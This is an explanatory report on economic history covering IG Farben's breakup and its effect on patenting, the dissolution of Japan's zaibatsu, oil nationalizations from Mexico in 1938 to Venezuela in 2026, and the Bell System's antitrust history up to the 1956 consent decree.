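Patents count for more if later patents resemble them more closely than earlier ones did, a rough measure of influence. Poege's estimate comparing 1952–61 with 1948–51 implies that a field where the index fell by 200 points produced about 77 percent more patents, or 36 more a year, than one where it did not fall (β = 0.107; e^(0.107 × ln 200) ≈ 1.77). For firms with no connection to IG Farben, the estimate is 0.089, which implies about 60 percent more patents.

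The 77 percent figure depends heavily on the logarithm. The same formula predicts 38 percent more patents for a fall of only 20 points, which would hardly change competition. Poege also tried a measure based only on how evenly IG Farben's patents in a field were spread across the occupation zones, regardless of how much the company had invested in that field. A difference of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with about 20 percent more patents, which is probably the safer estimate.

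Patenting in the affected fields followed the same trend as in other fields before the war and pulled ahead only after 1952, which suggests that the increase didn't come simply from IG Farben being strong in fields that were about to boom, such as plastics. The result also held when Poege allowed for bomb damage, dismantled factories and the loss of eastern Germany. Average patent quality dropped in 1952 and took a few years to recover, so some of the first jump in patents came from firms patenting lesser inventions.

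Data on 355 firms suggest that outsiders invented more because they were learning from the successors' research. Firms working on the same technologies as IG Farben increased their patenting, while selling the same products made little difference once Poege took technology into account. The successors stayed in the same broad fields but worked on increasingly different problems within them. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of “Competition and Innovation”*, notes that an earlier version of the study also found that new suppliers entered and prices fell.

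The evidence for a benefit is stronger here than for Standard Oil, where Taylor found no clear effect on patenting in the first decade. One likely reason is that IG Farben's regional works already had their own laboratories and made many of the same products, so they could compete as soon as they separated.

### How a zaibatsu worked

A zaibatsu was a group of companies under a family-owned holding company. The holding company controlled a bank, a trading company, mines and factories, and many of these controlled further companies. *Been There, Done That* (Morck and Nakamura, 2003) describes how families used such pyramids to control far more capital than they owned.

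Suppose a family pays ¥50 million for just over half of a holding company worth ¥100 million, enough to outvote the other investors. The holding company spends its ¥100 million on just over half of each of several companies worth ¥200 million in total. Those companies buy just over half of a third tier of companies worth ¥400 million. The family now controls ¥400 million of industry with ¥50 million of its own. It is entitled to only an eighth of the profits but can choose all the directors.

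In three of the four largest zaibatsu, the families owned most of the holding company at the top. According to Ericson, in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*, they held 64 percent of it at Mitsui, 83 percent at Sumitomo and all of it at Yasuda, but only 48 percent at Mitsubishi. Most of the outside money was invested in the companies below the holding companies.

The zaibatsu holding companies controlled their subsidiaries through shared directors, credit, and trade within the group as well as through shares, the economist Eleanor Hadley recalls in *A Trust Buster in Occupied Japan*. The main subsidiaries had to borrow from the group's bank and sell through its trading company. Some had contracts listing the subjects their boards could not discuss without the holding company's permission. Mitsui's trading company alone handled around 18 percent of Japan's foreign trade, according to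 Wakui's *Zaibatsu Break-ups*, and before the war Mitsui and Mitsubishi had financed the most powerful political parties.

Zaibatsu executives told the Americans that they had opposed the war and regarded the army as a rival. Hadley doubted this, since the three largest groups had doubled their share of Japanese corporate capital from 12 percent in 1941 to 24.5 percent in 1945. *Wartime Controls, Political Connections, and the Pricing of Zaibatsu Rents in Japan* (2026), a study of share prices between 1930 and 1943, also suggests that membership of a zaibatsu helped. On all three of the study's measures, military suppliers outside the groups earned their shareholders less than expected for their risk. The benefit was relative, because conditions were poor for most companies. Both findings suggest that zaibatsu companies did better out of the war than others, though neither shows that the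 families wanted it.

### Buying out the families

General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation of Japan through the Japanese government. In November 1945 his headquarters pressed the four largest zaibatsu into nominally volunteering to dissolve their holding companies. The head of Yasuda's bank, who had studied in the United States, had read about American policy in Germany and told the Yasuda family to accept. The other three groups found the demand incomprehensible.

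A Japanese agency, the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, carried out the plan. On 8 October 1946 its officials loaded 46 sealed boxes of Mitsui and Mitsubishi securities onto two trucks and drove them to a bank vault under armed guard. The Commission eventually took over the shareholdings of 83 holding companies. In March 1947 the government also named 56 members of ten families, who had to surrender their personal securities and resign as company officers.

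The Commission offered the shares first to each company's employees, then to people living near its factories and offices, and then to the wider public. By March 1950 employees had bought about 39 percent of the shares sold.

The Americans first planned to pay the families in bonds that the families could not sell or borrow against for ten years. Noda Iwajirō, a senior member of the Commission, objected that the families would have nothing to live on, and in June 1947 the government allowed payment in cash. Ericson estimates that the Mitsui families received almost ¥1.2 billion for holding-company shares with a face value of about ¥630 million. The Yasuda family received only ¥90 million for shares with a face value of ¥145 million.

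Ericson argues that a wealth tax and inflation did more damage to the families' wealth than the confiscation by the occupation that many histories describe. The tax, which the Japanese finance ministry proposed in 1946 to help pay off war bonds, took 85 percent of the ten largest families' taxable assets. Between December 1945 and December 1950, the assets of the 56 people fell by 17 percent in yen, but inflation brought the fall in purchasing power to 97 percent.

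Ericson is right that the families were paid for their shares, but the effects of the sale and the inflation are hard to separate. A family that exchanges factories for cash while prices are soaring loses the asset most likely to recover. Because they had sold, the families also missed most of the growth that followed.

### The purge and the list of 325

Hadley, who joined MacArthur's staff in April 1946, warned within two months that removing the holding companies would leave the other ties within each zaibatsu in place. Washington had ordered MacArthur to eliminate the zaibatsu themselves.

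In January 1947 the authorities extended their purge of wartime leaders to business and barred 1,335 executives from senior posts in private companies. The list of companies was carelessly drawn up and left out six of Mitsui's 22 main subsidiaries. A law of January 1948 went further and forced 2,798 of the zaibatsu families' relatives and appointees to resign, including some the purge had already covered. MacArthur's headquarters also ordered the two largest trading companies to dissolve. Mitsui's split into about 170 companies and Mitsubishi's into about 120.

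The Antimonopoly Act of April 1947 was meant to stop the zaibatsu from forming again. It banned holding companies and created a Fair Trade Commission, which could order a company far stronger than its competitors to transfer part of its business, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

The Deconcentration Law of December 1947 dealt with existing large companies. It covered any business whose size or spread "restricts competition or impairs the opportunity for others to engage in business independently". The Liquidation Commission needed only to show that a company was too powerful, whereas the officials who broke up Standard Oil had needed to prove misconduct. In February 1948 the Commission designated 325 companies, none of them banks.

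In the end it reorganised only 18 of them. It split Nippon Steel, Oji Paper and Dainippon Beer, each dominant in its industry, into competing companies. It required Mitsui's and Mitsubishi's mining companies to separate their lines of business.

### The reverse course

While the Commission was working through its list, Washington had begun to put Japan's economic recovery ahead of reforming the country, a change historians call the "reverse course". The United States withdrew FEC 230, the policy paper behind the deconcentration programme, in March 1948. A board of Americans then came to Tokyo to review the companies on the list, and most of the companies escaped breakup. In October the National Security Council made recovery the main aim of American policy in Japan after security.

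William Draper, a former investment banker who had become under secretary of the army, was one of the main people behind the change. He had previously overseen economic policy in the American zone of Germany. *How the "Grandpa of the VC Industry" Sabotaged the Rule of (Antitrust)*, an opinion article in The Sling, accuses him of undermining antitrust in both Germany and Japan. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, also wanted to put recovery first. Conservative newspapers also pressed for the change. In October 1947 the Chicago Daily Tribune called an order to list the families' belongings "the biggest burglary in history".

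Japanese leaders had opposed the programme from the start. Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister for most of the period from 1946 to 1954, feared that Japan could not recover without large companies. Hadley remembers businessmen and officials inviting Americans to geisha parties to learn their plans and change their minds. She also received letters from ordinary Japanese people telling her to keep going.

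The official explanation was that American taxpayers could no longer afford to support Japan. Hadley found this odd, because aid to Japan in 1947 cost $404 million, while the Pacific war had cost an estimated $100 billion. She thought the real reason was fear of communism. The Chinese communists were winning their civil war, and Washington wanted a strong Japan as an ally. Both explanations may be true, since a Japan that could support itself would also be a more useful ally.

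Hadley called the reversal a betrayal of the occupation's purpose. She argued that the groups had helped create Japan's undemocratic pre-war government, and that a new constitution would mean little if the same people held economic power. The strongest version of this fear did not come true. Japan remained a democracy, and by 1968 it had the world's second-largest economy. But this does not show that the breakups were unnecessary, because the most important step, removing the families, had already happened.

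Masu Uekusa, in *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan*, calls the programme "probably the greatest use of government power in modern times" to reform the structure of industry. Defeat made this possible because the zaibatsu had no army to protect them, and the politicians they had financed no longer made the final decisions. MacArthur did not need their votes, loans or campaign money, whereas a Japanese government before 1945 would have needed at least some of these.

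The Allies did not depend on the companies' owners, but they did come to rely on the companies. Once the Cold War began, they wanted steel, chemicals and ships from the places they governed, and arguments that a breakup would delay production became much more persuasive. In Japan, the Commission had already taken over the families' shares when policy changed, and the families never got their control back. Most of the 325 companies were still waiting for a decision, and they survived intact.

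IG Farben's breakup was completed in 1952, well into the Cold War, because the occupation zones had already largely divided the company. Its successors had been under separate management for years, and each had the support of an occupying power. By then, reuniting the company would have been more disruptive than leaving it divided.

The Allies were also quick to forgive individuals. An American court had sentenced Alfried Krupp, whose family owned the Krupp steel and arms combine, to 12 years in prison and confiscated his property. In January 1951 the American high commissioner released him and gave the property back. That July MacArthur's successors lifted the restrictions on the 56 zaibatsu family members and let purged executives return to their old posts.

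### From zaibatsu to keiretsu

In the 1950s many former zaibatsu companies came together again in looser groups called keiretsu. They bought small stakes in one another, did business together and relied on a shared main bank. The occupation had left the banks intact, so companies that needed money to rebuild could borrow from a familiar lender. The government also weakened the Antimonopoly Act in 1953, relaxing the limits on shareholdings between companies and removing the Fair Trade Commission's power to break up a company that had done nothing wrong. The pieces of Mitsubishi's trading company merged again in 1954, and most of Mitsui's had done so by 1959.

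Each company in a keiretsu owned a little of the others. Together they could block a takeover, but no single owner, whether a family or a holding company, could give orders to the rest or appoint all the boards. The ban on holding companies lasted until 1997.

Economists disagree about how much banks did to bring the zaibatsu groups back together. Miwa and Ramseyer (2003), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, treat the dissolution as a natural experiment, because it suddenly removed the main shareholders from many successful companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance. If the new ownership suited these companies badly, it should have affected their profits until they could change it. *Does Ownership Matter?* finds a link between ownership and profitability in the early 1950s that had disappeared by 1958, which suggests that companies had adjusted by then. It finds no evidence that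 former zaibatsu companies tried to strengthen their ties to banks between 1953 and 1958. This counts against the idea that banks reunited the groups in those years, though the ties may already have been strong by 1953.

Some of the families returned to business, but on a much smaller scale. Ōkura Kishichirō, whose family had run a mining and trading group, regained a hotel and golf resort when its employees sold him the shares they had bought from the Commission. He later hired Noda, who had overseen the sale of his family's shares, to run his hotels.

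## Host states and the foreign oil companies, 1938–1980

Unlike the Allies, who broke up companies in countries their own armies occupied, the governments of oil-producing countries had to deal with companies whose headquarters, tankers and customers were abroad. These companies' home governments were also usually far stronger than those of the oil producers. Until the 1970s seven American and European companies, known as the Seven Sisters, dominated the oil trade outside the United States and the communist countries. By 2012 state-owned companies controlled between 73 and 95 percent of the world's oil reserves, according to *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014). The higher figure includes all the oil in each state company's country, while the lower one includes only the company's share of the fields.

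### Concessions

A concession gave a company the sole right, for several decades, to look for oil over a large area and to own what it produced. In 1901 the shah of Persia granted William D'Arcy, a British investor, a 60-year concession over about three-quarters of the country. D'Arcy promised £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16 percent of the profits. In 1933 Saudi Arabia granted Standard Oil of California a concession, also for 60 years, and the company agreed to pay the king a royalty of four gold shillings a ton.

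The company decided how much oil to produce. It also set the posted price, the official price per barrel, which from about 1950 was the basis for its taxes. A government that needed money could ask the company to pump more but could not force it to.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why such contracts seldom kept their original terms. In his theory of the obsolescing bargain, bargaining power shifts from a foreign investor to the host state once the investment is built and cannot be moved. Eden and Molot explain that the company starts with the advantage because it can take its money to another country. Eden, Lenway and Schuler write that its assets become "hostages" after it invests, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004).

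Suppose an oilfield costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $300 million a year after running costs. The company wants at least $150 million a year to cover its capital and risk. Before it has spent anything, it will go elsewhere if the state asks for more than $150 million a year. The state earns nothing from oil that stays in the ground, so it may settle for much less.

Once the company has spent the billion, it cannot get the money back by leaving, and it would rather pump oil for $10 million a year than leave with nothing. If the state could earn $210 million a year by having its own engineers run the field less efficiently, it can refuse any lower offer and demand nearly all of the $300 million.

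| | Before the investment | Afterwards, if the state can produce and sell the oil | Afterwards, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least the company will accept | $150 million a year | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| What the state earns without the company | Nothing | $210 million a year | Nothing |
| Possible payments to the state | Up to $150 million | $210 million to nearly $300 million | Anything up to nearly $300 million |

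If the state cannot produce or sell the oil itself, neither side earns anything until they agree, and the outcome depends on which can hold out longer. A company with fields in ten countries can usually hold out longer than a government with one main export. The state also has to consider whether anyone will make the next large investment. The argument applies only to assets that stay where they are, and AI models are much less certain to do so than oil wells.

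### Mexico, 1938

Decker and Bucheli count three waves of expropriation since 1900. In the first, during the 1920s and 1930s, revolutionary governments expelled foreign firms, especially energy companies, and replaced them with state-owned ones. Under Mexico's 1917 constitution, oil in the ground belonged to the nation, but foreign companies still ran the industry twenty years later.

In May 1937 Mexican oil workers went on strike for higher pay. A government board awarded them a rise worth 26 million pesos a year, and on 1 March 1938 the Supreme Court rejected the companies' appeal. The companies still refused to accept all of the award's terms. On 18 March President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the property of 17 companies. The largest belonged to the Royal Dutch Shell group, and Standard Oil of New Jersey also lost its fields.

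The companies withdrew their foreign staff, denied Mexico tankers and spare parts, and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Production fell by nearly a fifth in 1938. But Mexican workers knew the fields well enough to keep them running, and Mexicans used a growing share of the oil. Germany, Italy and Japan bought much of what was left.

The British government protested so sharply that Mexico broke off diplomatic relations. President Franklin Roosevelt accepted Mexico's right to take the property if it paid. With a world war approaching, he cared more about having a friendly neighbour than about helping Standard Oil. In November 1941 the United States and Mexico agreed to appoint one expert each to value the American companies' losses. In April 1942 the experts settled on about $24 million plus interest, far less than the companies had claimed. Much of the disagreement was over oil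 still in the ground, which Mexico said had never belonged to the companies. Mexico settled with the Shell company in 1947 for $81 million plus interest.

### Iran, 1951–1954

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, held the concession that had replaced D'Arcy's and ran the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British government owned most of its shares. In 1950 the company paid Britain about three times as much in tax as it paid Iran. That December, American companies agreed to split their Saudi profits equally with the Saudi government. Anglo-Iranian made a similar offer a few weeks later, but by then Iran's parliament was close to nationalizing the company. Parliament did so in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister in April.

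Mahdavi explains why Iran acted so much earlier than Saudi Arabia by comparing their shares of oil profits. Between 1930 and 1950, the British consistently took more of the profits from Iranian oil than Iran did, while the Saudi and American shares were nearly equal. His later book, *Power Grab*, adds that when each government learned what other countries were getting, the Saudi government was secure and the Iranian one was weak.

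Anglo-Iranian withdrew its British staff, and the other large companies refused to carry or buy Iranian oil. In June 1952 British forces forced the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, into Aden, where Anglo-Iranian sued for the cargo. The companies raised production in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, so the loss of Iranian oil hardly affected their customers. Iranian output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to less than 30,000 in 1952. Iran lacked senior engineers, but they would not have helped much while it had almost no buyers.

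The British government considered seizing Abadan by force in 1951 but dropped the idea when President Truman opposed it. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, feared that communists would benefit from the crisis and approved a joint British and American plan to remove Mossadegh. A first attempt failed on the night of 15 August 1953, and the shah fled the country. On 19 August, army units and crowds, some of them paid by the plotters, overthrew the government.

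Historians still argue over how much foreign agents contributed to the coup against Mossadegh. He had lost important clerical allies and dissolved parliament after a referendum without a secret ballot, so he had many Iranian enemies. But in documents released in 2013, the CIA acknowledged directing the coup.

In 1954 the new government signed an agreement with a consortium of foreign companies. Anglo-Iranian took 40 percent, American companies another 40, Shell 14 and a French company 6. Iran kept the legal ownership of the oil and the refinery that it had gained through Mossadegh's nationalization, and it received half the profits. But it had failed to take control of its industry, because the consortium decided how much to produce and sold the oil.

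### Libya and Occidental, 1970

Muammar Qaddafi and other army officers seized power in Libya in September 1969 and soon demanded a higher posted price. Exxon, then called Standard Oil of New Jersey, could replace Libyan oil with oil from its fields elsewhere. Occidental Petroleum, a much smaller American company, could not, because it got almost all its foreign oil from Libya and had promised most of it to customers in Europe.

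From the late spring of 1970, the Libyan government ordered Occidental to cut production, officially to conserve the fields. By August the company's permitted output had fallen from about 800,000 barrels a day to 440,000. The timing helped Libya. The Suez Canal had been closed since the 1967 war, and in May 1970 a bulldozer in Syria broke the pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean. Gulf oil had to reach Europe by tanker around Africa, and there were too few tankers, while Libyan oil only had to cross the Mediterranean.

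Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to sell him replacement oil at close to cost so that he could resist. Exxon offered it only at the ordinary commercial price, and he gave in at the start of September. The posted price rose at once from $2.23 to $2.53 a barrel, and Occidental's tax rate went from 50 to 58 percent.

If a barrel cost 33 cents to produce, Libya's share before the deal was half of $1.90, or 95 cents. After it, Libya's share was 58 percent of $2.20, or about $1.28. The government had raised its income per barrel by a third, although it owned none of the wells.

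The other companies in Libya accepted similar terms within weeks. In January 1971 they promised to share oil with any member of the group that Libya cut off, which was the help Hammer had needed. By then the Gulf states were demanding better terms too, and in February the companies agreed at Tehran to pay them more. Libya took 51 percent of Occidental's operations in 1973.

### Buying Aramco

Saudi Arabia bought the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, in stages from its four American owners, Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California. Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, wanted to keep their engineers and customers, so he proposed "participation", in which the state would buy a growing share. The agreement of 1972 gave the state 25 percent from the following year and 51 percent a decade later.

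This timetable lasted less than two years. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. The posted price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 by January 1974. Kuwait obtained 60 percent of its oil company that year, and Saudi Arabia then obtained the same share of its own. Saudi Arabia finished paying for the rest in 1980.

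The price was based on updated book value, roughly the cost of Aramco's installations adjusted for inflation and wear, and included nothing for the oil underground. The former owners stayed on as contractors for a fee of about 21 cents a barrel, and they continued to buy most of the oil. Aramco did not have a Saudi president until 1984, when Ali al-Naimi took the post. He had joined the company as an office boy in the 1940s, and it had later sent him to university in the United States.

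### Why Iran failed and the others succeeded

Algeria took 51 percent of the French oil companies operating there in 1971, and Iraq seized its main foreign-owned fields in 1972. Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975 and Venezuela in 1976. None of these countries faced a boycott as severe as the one against Iran.

The largest change was in the supply of oil. In 1951 the companies could replace Iran's output from other countries within months. By the early 1970s demand had grown greatly, American production had passed its peak, and Texas no longer had idle wells in reserve for an emergency. A boycott of a large producer would have left the companies' own customers short of oil.

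Producers also had more ways to sell. Smaller American companies, state-owned firms from Italy and Japan, and buyers in the Soviet bloc were looking for oil, and independent shipowners had tankers for hire. But even in 1973, when the shah took over running Iran's fields, the large companies still effectively prevented Iran from selling freely on the open market, as John Duffield notes in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Mahdavi's book.

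More of the companies' staff were local by then, and many had studied abroad at company expense. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, after the companies cut the posted price, and it let governments compare contracts and bargain together. But OPEC won only modest gains in its first ten years, when oil was plentiful, so organization alone was probably not enough.

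Finally, armed intervention had become less likely. Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf at the end of 1971. The United States was trying to get out of Vietnam and relied on Iran and Saudi Arabia to keep order in the Gulf. Ghobashy (1974) observed in *The Changing Attitudes in the World Oil Community* that governments unable to pay full compensation had often faced retaliation encouraged by the companies, but that this was changing.

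### Counting expropriations

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin built the main dataset on expropriations in developing countries. He counted "acts", each covering all the firms that a country took over in one industry in one year, so seizing ten oil companies in the same year counted as one act. The extended dataset, which covers 1960 to 1985, contains 598 acts in 79 countries. The number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975, and they had almost stopped by 1985. Only 28 of the more than 300 governments that held office in those countries carried out 374 of the acts.

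Kobrin expected the decline to continue, and *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* found that it did. It judged a revival unlikely because poor countries were protecting foreign investors and selling off state companies. Oil expropriations increased when prices rose again in the 2000s.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, who summarise their research on VoxEU, studied 73 oil nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. They asked why a government would seize a company when oil prices are high, since a tax linked to the price could raise money without driving out a more efficient producer. They argue that nobody can force a government to honour such a tax agreement. The government keeps its word only while the future benefits of having the company there exceed the immediate gain from seizure. A price spike raises that gain at once, but the later benefits depend on oil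 prices in more ordinary years. They found that seizures were more likely when prices were above their long-run trend and when leaders faced few checks on their power. The pattern held within individual countries over time, so it does not merely reflect differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

Mahdavi tested similar ideas with 62 oil producers from 1945 to 2005. In simplified form, the model is:

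log(p / (1 − p)) = country effect + β₁ × price shock + β₂ × democracy score + β₃ × OPEC membership + β₄ × nationalizations elsewhere last year + other controls

Here *p* is the chance that a country founds a state-owned oil company in a given year. The price shock is the part of the oil price that the previous year's price and the long-run trend do not predict.

A price shock of three standard deviations raised the estimated chance of nationalization from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy lowered it from 3 percent to under 1 percent, and joining OPEC raised it from 1 percent to nearly 5 percent. After the price rise of 1973–74, Qatar's estimated chance went from 35 to 62 percent. Countries were also more likely to nationalize soon after others had, presumably because retaliation against all of them was less likely.

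The study dates each nationalization to the founding of the state oil company. In Iraq, that was eight years before the government took the main fields. Mahdavi also concedes that the model does not fit Iran, because prices were low in 1951 and Mossadegh faced more checks on his power than most autocrats did. Anger over an unequal split of the profits explains that case better.

### Output and power at home

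Foreign companies were generally more efficient, and Guriev and his colleagues say that past expropriations reduced output and national income. Oil output is an imperfect measure of efficiency, though, because many governments wanted to pump less and charge more. Kuwait's output fell by more than a third between 1972 and 1975, largely by choice. Saudi production rose from under 4 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 10 million in 1980, while the state was buying out Aramco. Iran's output collapsed in 1951 because of the boycott.

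Within the producing countries, the main beneficiaries were often the people already in office. In the book chapter *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, Mahdavi (2020) finds that nationalization increased the state's share of oil revenue and made both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. He also argues that insecure leaders are the most likely to take over production, because they need money quickly and can worry less about the distant future. If so, the survival finding is more impressive, since one would expect such leaders to fall sooner than others.

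Bauerle Danzman offers another reason why weak leaders nationalize. A company that expects a leader to fall may refuse to renegotiate with him, leaving him few options besides seizure.

Qaddafi stayed in power until 2011. In Mexico, the ruling party used jobs and money from the state oil company, Pemex, to reward its supporters for decades. The shah took control of Iran's oil industry in 1973 but lost his throne in 1979. State oil companies can also become hard to control, and Mahdavi calls Angola's Sonangol "a state within a state". The public gained where governments spent the revenue well, but state ownership did not guarantee that they would.

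### Venezuela since January 2026

Venezuela nationalized its oil in 1976, let foreign companies back in during the 1990s, and in 2007 required them to give the state company, PDVSA, control of their largest projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left instead. In 2019 an arbitration tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion. PDVSA declined through years of mismanagement, corruption and, later, American sanctions.

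On 3 January 2026 US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and reformed the oil law that month. New regulations in July allowed private companies into everything from wells to petrol stations and did not mention PDVSA, the state oil company, according to World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026). PDVSA had been handing management of some fields to Chevron and others since 2022.

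In August President Donald Trump announced a deal with Venezuela for American control of oil fields with 65 billion barrels of reserves. *Trump hails "biggest oil deal in world history" with Venezuela* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the US government is to receive shares in the companies involved and a guaranteed supply of oil at cost, with a Pentagon office in charge. Officials at first disagreed about whether the deal was final, and some details remained unsettled after Rodríguez confirmed it. In November ExxonMobil signed a memorandum about returning to Venezuela, but it is not a contract, according to *Venezuela signs a memorandum with ExxonMobil for the oil major's return* (MercoPress, 2026). As recently as March 2025 Rodríguez had accused the company of conspiring against her country.

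Production averaged 1.224 million barrels a day in October, the ninth monthly increase in a row, according to official figures in La Verdad's *La producción petrolera nacional mantiene el crecimiento y sube un 1,49 %* (2026). That is little more than a third of its late-1990s level.

Rodríguez said on 1 December that the Venezuelan state still controls its oil, according to *O controle dos hidrocarbonetos está nas mãos do Estado venezuelano* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. She is right about the oil underground, which the constitution makes public property. But private companies increasingly decide how to produce and sell it, and a foreign government is to own part of some of them. Venezuela's position therefore resembles Iran's after 1954 more than Saudi Arabia's after 1980.

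The bargain could shift again. Chevron plans to invest $7 billion in its Venezuelan ventures and double their output between the end of 2026 and 2031, according to The Rio Times' *Chevron Targets 300,000 Barrels in Venezuela* (2026). Once Chevron has spent the money, a later Venezuelan government could threaten its wells much as Hugo Chávez did in 2007, but that government would have to deal with the US government as a shareholder.

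## The Bell System, 1913–1984

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had its wires, factories and customers in the United States, so it couldn't wait out a dispute in another country as the oil companies did. Even so, the government took seventy years to break up the company.

AT&T owned local telephone companies across the country, the long-distance lines between them, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research arm Bell Laboratories. Together they formed the Bell System. In 1956 it controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, and it employed 598,000 people, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). It was the largest private company in the world by assets.

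### The Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T's first monopoly ended in the 1890s, when its main patents expired. Independent companies wired the small towns it had ignored, then competed with it in the cities, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. That year J. P. Morgan's banking group took over AT&T and made Theodore Vail its president. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how Vail bought rivals or agreed to divide territory with them. He also accepted government control of rates, which AT&T had long opposed.

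The independents complained to the Justice Department. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the attorney general a letter making three promises, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. AT&T would sell its stake of about 30 percent in Western Union, the main telegraph company. It would also stop buying competing telephone companies if the federal regulator objected, and connect independents to its long-distance lines. President Wilson found it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered.

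Under the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T kept every telephone company it had already bought. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* says that the attorney general soon interpreted the commitment loosely, and that from 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold as many telephones to other independents. Janson and Yoo think the commitment worked better than that, since the number of lines AT&T bought fell every year from 1913 to 1916. They also found that the independents proposed the swaps, because competing with AT&T in the same towns had become too expensive. The commitment probably slowed AT&T down, but it could not keep rivals in business once they wanted to sell.

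### A year under the Post Office

Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telephones since 1913. In the summer of 1918 he told Congress that wartime control would guard against spies and strikes. The House agreed by 222 votes to 4, and the government took over the telephone and telegraph systems on 31 July.

Congress had not specified how much to pay. Vail told colleagues he had never felt so helpless, but he told Burleson, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson came to regard him as a friend and adviser. Their contract kept AT&T's dividend at $8 a share, allowed generously for depreciation and made the government responsible for any losses. AT&T's managers stayed in their jobs.

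Burleson then raised rates, which AT&T had found hard to do through state and city regulators. He introduced installation fees of $5 to $15 in August and raised long-distance and local rates in early 1919. Together these came to about $50 million. Ten states won injunctions against some of the local increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions. The system still lost money, and the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million.

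Burleson also thought competition was wasteful. He ordered telephone companies to work out mergers and approved 34 mergers between competitors. Janson and Yoo argue that this did much to restore AT&T's monopoly. By the time the government returned the wires at the end of July 1919, the higher rates had angered customers and the unions were on strike. Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law in 1921.

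### Regulation under the Act of 1934

The Communications Act of 1934 gave a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), authority over interstate telephone rates, while state commissions continued to set local rates. Regulators generally let a telephone company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on the capital it had invested.

This gave AT&T a reason to have its local companies overpay its manufacturer, Western Electric. Suppose regulators allow a 7 percent return on investment, and a local Bell company needs a switchboard that an outside manufacturer sells for $100,000. If it pays Western Electric $120,000 instead, Western makes an extra $20,000. The local company recovers the higher price from its subscribers over the years, and its permitted profit in the first year rises from $7,000 to $8,400. AT&T benefits from both gains because it owns both companies.

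The FCC had too few staff and too little information to prevent this. Two former heads of the bureau that regulated AT&T later testified that the bureau had never been able to regulate the company effectively, according to Judge Harold Greene's 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*.

### The Defense Department and the decree of 1956

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. The department also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents.

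AT&T turned to the military for help. Bell Laboratories had helped develop Allied radar in the Second World War, and AT&T now ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked the secretary of defense to help get the suit suspended until the Korean War ended. Watzinger and colleagues say AT&T got its delay, while Greene says the attorney general refused. Either way, the court record shows almost no activity for about two years.

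The Eisenhower administration was more sympathetic to AT&T. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a conference in West Virginia. By the lawyer's account, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up with "no real injury" to its business. Soon afterwards Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter, drafted by AT&T, which said that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

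AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it would accept in 1954, and the consent decree of January 1956 largely followed it. The company kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone, and later ones for reasonable royalties. It also had to stay out of every business except regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers.

Stanley Barnes, who had headed the Antitrust Division, defended the decree by arguing that regulators could control AT&T's prices if the company stayed in regulated business. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

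### What the free patents did

The decree made 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, free to license. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues tested whether other companies built on the patents more as a result.

The study uses 4,533 Bell patents published before the 1949 suit. It compares them with 70,180 patents from the same years and technical classes that inventors had cited equally often up to 1949. A later patent has to cite earlier inventions it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on work. In simplified form, the equation is:

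citations of a patent by other companies in a year = β × (Bell patent) + year effect + error

The study estimates β separately for each year. It was close to zero until 1954, so the two groups had followed the same trend. It rose in 1955, after AT&T had offered free licences, and fell back around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

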